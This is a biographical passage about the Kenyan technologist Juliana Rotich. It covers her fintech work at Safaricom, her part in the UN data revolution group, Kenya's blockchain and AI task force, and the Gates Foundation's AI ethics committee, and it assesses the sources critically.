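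She also spoke on a panel called "African Leapfrogging" at the 2023 DLD conference in Munich. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development that richer countries went through. M-Pesa is the usual example, because it gave many Kenyans an account on their phone before they had one at a bank. According to DLD's page on Rotich, the panel was about how Africa could make more of its potential and where it was already overtaking other regions.

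Safaricom makes a strong version of this argument, linking mobile money to a rise in financial inclusion from 23% at M-Pesa's launch to 84%, according to TechTrendsKE. The claim that M-Pesa contributed is convincing, but banks and rival mobile services also expanded over those years, so M-Pesa cannot account for the whole increase.

What Rotich herself built is harder to identify. The Doha Forum and DLD describe her responsibilities without naming a product she launched. Integrations tend to become part of other companies' services, and a bank or retailer that connects to M-Pesa has little reason to mention who arranged it at Safaricom. Rotich is unlikely to have built Daraja 3.0, a large upgrade to the developer platform, because Waititu presented it in November 2025, more than two years after the last dated report of her at the company.

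In *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board*, Sakwa (2023) reported in September 2023 that Rotich was still head of Safaricom's fintech solutions department when she joined a Gates Foundation committee on AI. She therefore stayed at least eighteen months, more than twice as long as at BASF. The date she left is uncertain.

### Digital public infrastructure

Mobile money is often grouped with government systems as digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data on which public and private services run. Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya's digital infrastructure won't create jobs without human-centred innovation, experts say* counts services like M-Pesa among the foundations of Kenya's digital economy, along with digital identity and eCitizen, the government's online portal. Speakers at the discussion it covers complained that many startups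 still spend time and money building services that already exist. Startups can avoid some of that work by connecting to a shared payment system, which is the practical reason for the integrations Rotich's department handled.

The government introduced eCitizen in 2014, and it is now the main online route to over 20,000 state services, according to Citizen Digital's *Inside eCitizen*. AAE Speakers Bureau's profile of Rotich, updated in May 2025, calls her chief executive of "Electronic Citizens Solutions", a post that is unconfirmed. The company appears to be Electronic Citizen Services (ECS), the private consortium that runs the portal.

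## Advisory posts on data, technology policy and AI

Rotich has advised the United Nations, the Kenyan government and the Gates Foundation, each time as one member of a group. These groups could recommend actions, but others decided whether to take them.

### The UN data group

The Millennium Development Goals, a set of UN targets on poverty, health and education, ran until 2015. In 2014 governments were negotiating their replacement, the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and needed a way to measure progress. On 29 August that year the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, appointed the UN Independent Expert Advisory Group on Data Revolution to advise him, according to the group's *About the Independent Expert Advisory Group*. "Data revolution" meant the rapid growth in the amount and variety of data that new technology produces.

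UN News' *Data revolution advisory group named by UN Secretary-General* reports that the group had 24 members, from governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations. The co-chairs were Enrico Giovannini, a former head of Italy's statistical institute, and Robin Li, who co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu. Five members ran their countries' official statistics. The group's own list places three members in African countries: Rotich, who was then running Ushahidi; Pali Lehohla, South Africa's statistician-general; and Rakesh Rajani, whose Tanzanian organisation Twaweza campaigned for public access to information.

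Aidnography's *The UN’s technocratic answer to the ‘data revolution’* (2014) accepted that the group's members were experts, but asked why the UN had chosen such a conservative and "statistics-driven approach". The description fit most of the group. Rotich and Rajani were partial exceptions, because they worked with information from ordinary citizens. But Ushahidi's reports come from whoever chooses to send one, so a statistician would not use them to estimate how many people in a district are hungry.

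The group published *A World that Counts* in November 2014, less than three months after Ban appointed the group's members. They worried that official figures left out whole groups of people and often came too late to be useful. They also thought that, unless governments acted, the gap between people with and without good information would widen and the risk of human rights abuses would grow.

They made five proposals:

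- The UN should bring governments, companies and civil society together to agree on common principles for data, including legal, technical and privacy standards.
- A network of data-innovation organisations should share technology and find places where countries could use the same infrastructure.
- Governments should endorse a new stream of funding at a conference in Addis Ababa in July 2015, and some money should go towards teaching people to use data.
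- A Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data should coordinate the work, hold a world forum and arrange for companies to share data.
- An "SDGs data lab" should quickly produce a first set of indicators, with a public dashboard.

Several of these had results. A 2015 document for the UN Statistical Commission set out plans for three follow-up bodies: an expert group on SDG indicators, a senior group to coordinate monitoring, and a world forum. Data-Pop Alliance's *Announcement of UN World Data Forum Program Committee* traces the forum back to the earlier expert group's report, which took three months to produce. The partnership began in 2015. Two years later, it had more than 250 member organisations and was supporting national data plans in Kenya and several other countries (Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, 2017).

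It is less certain whether better data improved anyone's life. *A World that Counts* assumed it would, by making governments more efficient and easier to hold to account. *Revisiting the assumptions of the data revolution as an accelerator* (2025), a review of what followed, found that many of the recommendations on producing data had taken effect around the world, but that the impact on the goals was inconsistent. This is not very surprising, because a ministry that learns which villages lack clean water still needs the money, and a reason, to dig wells.

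The members issued their proposals jointly, so Rotich's own contribution is unknown.

### Kenya's task force on blockchain and AI

On 28 February 2018 Joe Mucheru, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information and communications technology, set up a task force through Gazette Notice No. 2095, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Distributed Ledgers Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018) quotes the notice, which called for an analysis of technologies that could transform the economy, including 5G mobile networks, internet-connected devices, AI and blockchain. A blockchain, the best-known kind of distributed ledger, is a record of transactions that many computers hold copies of, so nobody can change an old entry undetected.

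Bitange Ndemo, whom Hersman had announced as an iHub investor two years earlier, chaired the task force. CIO Africa listed Rotich under "Technology and Industry" and said all the task force's members had worked with the government directly or indirectly. Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce* reported that Mucheru wanted the state to have a "single source of truth" to confirm people's identities. Kenya's central bank and markets regulator had both warned the public about virtual currencies, the most familiar use of blockchain. Mucheru said Kenya need not be the first country to adopt the technology but should not be the last.

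The task force had to advise on the next five years and set milestones for 2027 and 2032. Its 192-page report was ready by November 2018 (Kondo, 2018, *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*), but Mucheru did not receive it until the following July. By then the task force had grown from 11 members to 14. Rotich was running BASF's East African business for much of 2018, so she must have fitted the task force around a full-time job.

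Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's blockchain adoption* reports 12 recommendations. The members saw corruption as the main obstacle to Kenya's development and thought that blockchain and AI could reduce it by making transactions easier to inspect. South Africa Today reported that they recommended land registries on a blockchain and a digital national currency. They also wanted a national payment gateway connecting banks, cash machines and mobile money, which Ndemo said would make transactions cheaper. According to Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, Ndemo added that using the technologies in general elections would eliminate disputes between rival parties.

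The argument about corruption is weaker than it looks, and Ndemo's claim that disputes would disappear was much too strong. A blockchain makes it hard to alter a record secretly, but it doesn't ensure that the record was true when someone entered it. If an official takes a bribe to register a plot of land in the wrong name, the blockchain permanently records the wrong owner. Similarly, people can use a ledger to check that nobody changed a polling station's figures afterwards, but not that the officials there counted honestly.

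*Old Cracks, New Tech* (Nyabola, 2021), a policy brief for a University of Oxford commission, gives the fullest account of the AI recommendations. Nyabola found the task force less specific about AI than about blockchain. The task force expected AI to help the government analyse data, make decisions faster and predict events. In healthcare, it expected shorter waits for triage and easier access to specialists. AI would also give farmers better warning of droughts and pests, and alert factories when a machine was about to fail.

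The task force gave two Kenyan examples, both from private companies. Twiga Foods, which supplies produce to small shops, used AI and blockchain to track goods and to judge which customers it could safely give credit. M-Shule used AI to adjust lessons to each pupil's level. To encourage more projects like these, the members recommended several measures:

- "regulatory sandboxes", in which the government suspends certain laws so that companies can test a new technology without breaking them;
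- an extended fibre-optic network and more partnerships between the state and private companies;
- a national panel of experts to follow AI developments abroad and prepare the ministry for them;
- public education about the technologies and what they might lead to.

The members also warned that AI could put many people out of work, especially in the civil service, and make it easier for the state to watch its citizens. Criminals or armed groups could use it in cyberattacks and drones. Systems could also be biased or trained on bad data. The members considered this a particular risk in Kenya because local data was scarce, so many systems had been trained on data from countries quite unlike it. They recommended more local research in response.

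Mucheru promised the government's full support, a period of public comment and a debate in parliament. But Nyabola found that by May 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one recommendation, a single identity database known as the Huduma Number. Even this owed little to the task force, because Mucheru was already talking about such a system when he appointed the members, and the government announced the data collection in February 2019, five months before he received their report.

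The database was to hold biometric details of every resident over six, and officials threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued, arguing that Kenya's identity system already discriminated against them and that the new one did nothing to fix this. The government had to suspend the scheme and hurriedly pass a data protection law. Nyabola criticises the task force for planning to use so much personal data before that law existed. Her criticism is persuasive, since the members had warned about surveillance and still endorsed the database.

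Nyabola describes Rotich as one of the people who led the task force, but Ndemo was its only chair. The ministry lists her as an ordinary member, and nothing connects her with a particular recommendation.

Kenya has since produced a national AI strategy. Some of its drafters, including Linet Kwamboka of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which the UN group had proposed, discussed it at a 2025 conference on AI in Africa. It is unclear how much the strategy took from the 2019 report. The task force finished before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, so the drafters would have had to rethink much of the report anyway.

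### The Gates Foundation's AI committee

In March 2023 the Gates Foundation set up an internal task force to decide how to use AI in its work on health and poverty. It also began to recruit a committee of outsiders. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, wrote in *The first principles guiding our work with AI* that the committee would comment on the design of programmes, advise on avoiding bias and unintended harm, and "provide accountability" within the foundation and among the organisations it funds, though he did not mention any power to stop a grant.

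The foundation was still forming the committee in June, when Beasley (2023) interviewed Zameer Brey, the official in charge, for *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*. By then the foundation had closed a call for projects using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. More than 1,300 teams from nearly 50 countries had applied for grants of $100,000. On 10 August the foundation announced the winners, nearly 50 projects, and said that Rotich "has agreed to serve" on the committee, as quoted in Hejnu's *Gates Foundation funds nearly 50 projects advancing equitable AI access*. This wording suggests that the committee had barely started, so it probably had little influence on the first round of grants.

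The committee's name varies between sources. Suzman called it an "ethics and equity advisory committee", the August announcement used "AI Ethics and Safety Advisory committee", and Rotich wrote on LinkedIn in September that she had joined the "AI and Ethics Board". These are almost certainly the same body, because the foundation described only one outside committee on AI and Rotich was announcing one appointment.

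The headline of Sakwa's article about the appointment mistakenly put Rotich on the board of the foundation itself, although the article quoted her correctly. The mistake may have come from her use of the word "board". She had joined a specialist committee with a much narrower job than the governing board, which the Gates Foundation (2022) created more than a year before her appointment to advise the co-chairs and senior managers on running the organisation. According to GeekWire, the governing board's members in August 2022 included Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates, Suzman and the telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa.

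The committee's other members are harder to identify. One may be Rachel Adams, a South African researcher on AI governance. The World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams* says that she serves on an expert committee for the foundation, but not which one. It is also unclear what advice the committee has given and whether it still meets.

### Other boards

Rotich served on the Vision 2030 Delivery Board, which oversees work on the Kenyan government's long-term development plan. CIO Africa's *Juliana Rotich Gets Role In Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* listed this as a current post in 2023, while the Doha Forum's biography lists both it and her time at Microsoft's 4Afrika initiative as past. Microsoft formed the initiative's advisory council in October 2013 to guide its investments in Africa.

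In March 2018 she joined the board of the Standard Group, the media company that owns The Standard newspaper. As an independent non-executive director, she helped supervise the company without working for it. She resigned effective 18 September 2023. The company's notice gave no reason, and she had agreed to join the Gates committee at least five weeks earlier, though Sakwa mentions the two together as if she had left the board for the committee.

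Her closest commercial link to AI is her seat on the board of Atlas AI, a company that predicts crop yields and living standards in developing countries. A director of such a company has a financial interest in the use of its predictions, which would be worth declaring on an AI ethics committee. There is no sign that the two roles conflicted in practice. She has also been on the board of Girl Effect, a non-profit that works with adolescent girls, and has advised the Lemelson Foundation, an American funder of inventors, since January 2017.

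Princeton University's *Juliana Rotich, Information Technologist and Entrepreneur, Kenya* (2025) calls her a former member of Safaricom's board of directors, which is probably a mistake. The Standard in 2022 and CIO Africa in 2023 both give the company as Safaricom Money Transfer Service Ltd, and neither mentions a seat at Safaricom itself. They are more likely to be right, because both were published while she held the post and someone could easily have shortened the company's name. Princeton's page is also out of date in listing her as a current member of the 4Afrika council.

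### Her statements on AI

Rotich made her clearest public statement on AI in the Gates Foundation's (2023) announcement of 10 August. She said that new technology often benefits some places much more than others because of existing discrimination and inequality, and that AI was "no different". She called for developers to work responsibly and ethically, with users' needs in mind. In a passage quoted by Condia, she added that "solutions can be transformative when they are locally inspired."

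She made a similar argument about routers in her 2013 TED talk. In both cases she wanted the people who would use a technology to influence its design. The argument is probably stronger for AI, because a router built for Europe still works in Kenya until the power fails, while a language model trained on little Swahili will be worse every time someone uses it in Swahili.

The statement is also close to the foundation's own position, as one would expect in its press release, so it gives little idea of where she might disagree. Her views on regulating AI and testing models for safety are unclear, and the recommendations of the Kenyan task force should not be taken as hers.

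Two months later, on 10 October, she discussed AI on a panel with Bill Gates at the foundation's Grand Challenges meeting in Dakar, Senegal. The other speakers were Adams; Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana; and Sierra Leone's chief minister, David Sengeh. Research ICT Africa (2023), where Adams then worked, had announced the panel. The summary in Grand Challenges' *AI for the World* (2023) says the speakers stressed that AI should reach people in poorer places and meet their needs. It does not attribute any specific remarks to Rotich.

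On 20 November 2025 she gave a talk at Princeton in the Africa Impact Lectures series. The university's notice introduced her as a leading voice on innovation, governance and "ethical tech", and described her career but not the lecture's subject.
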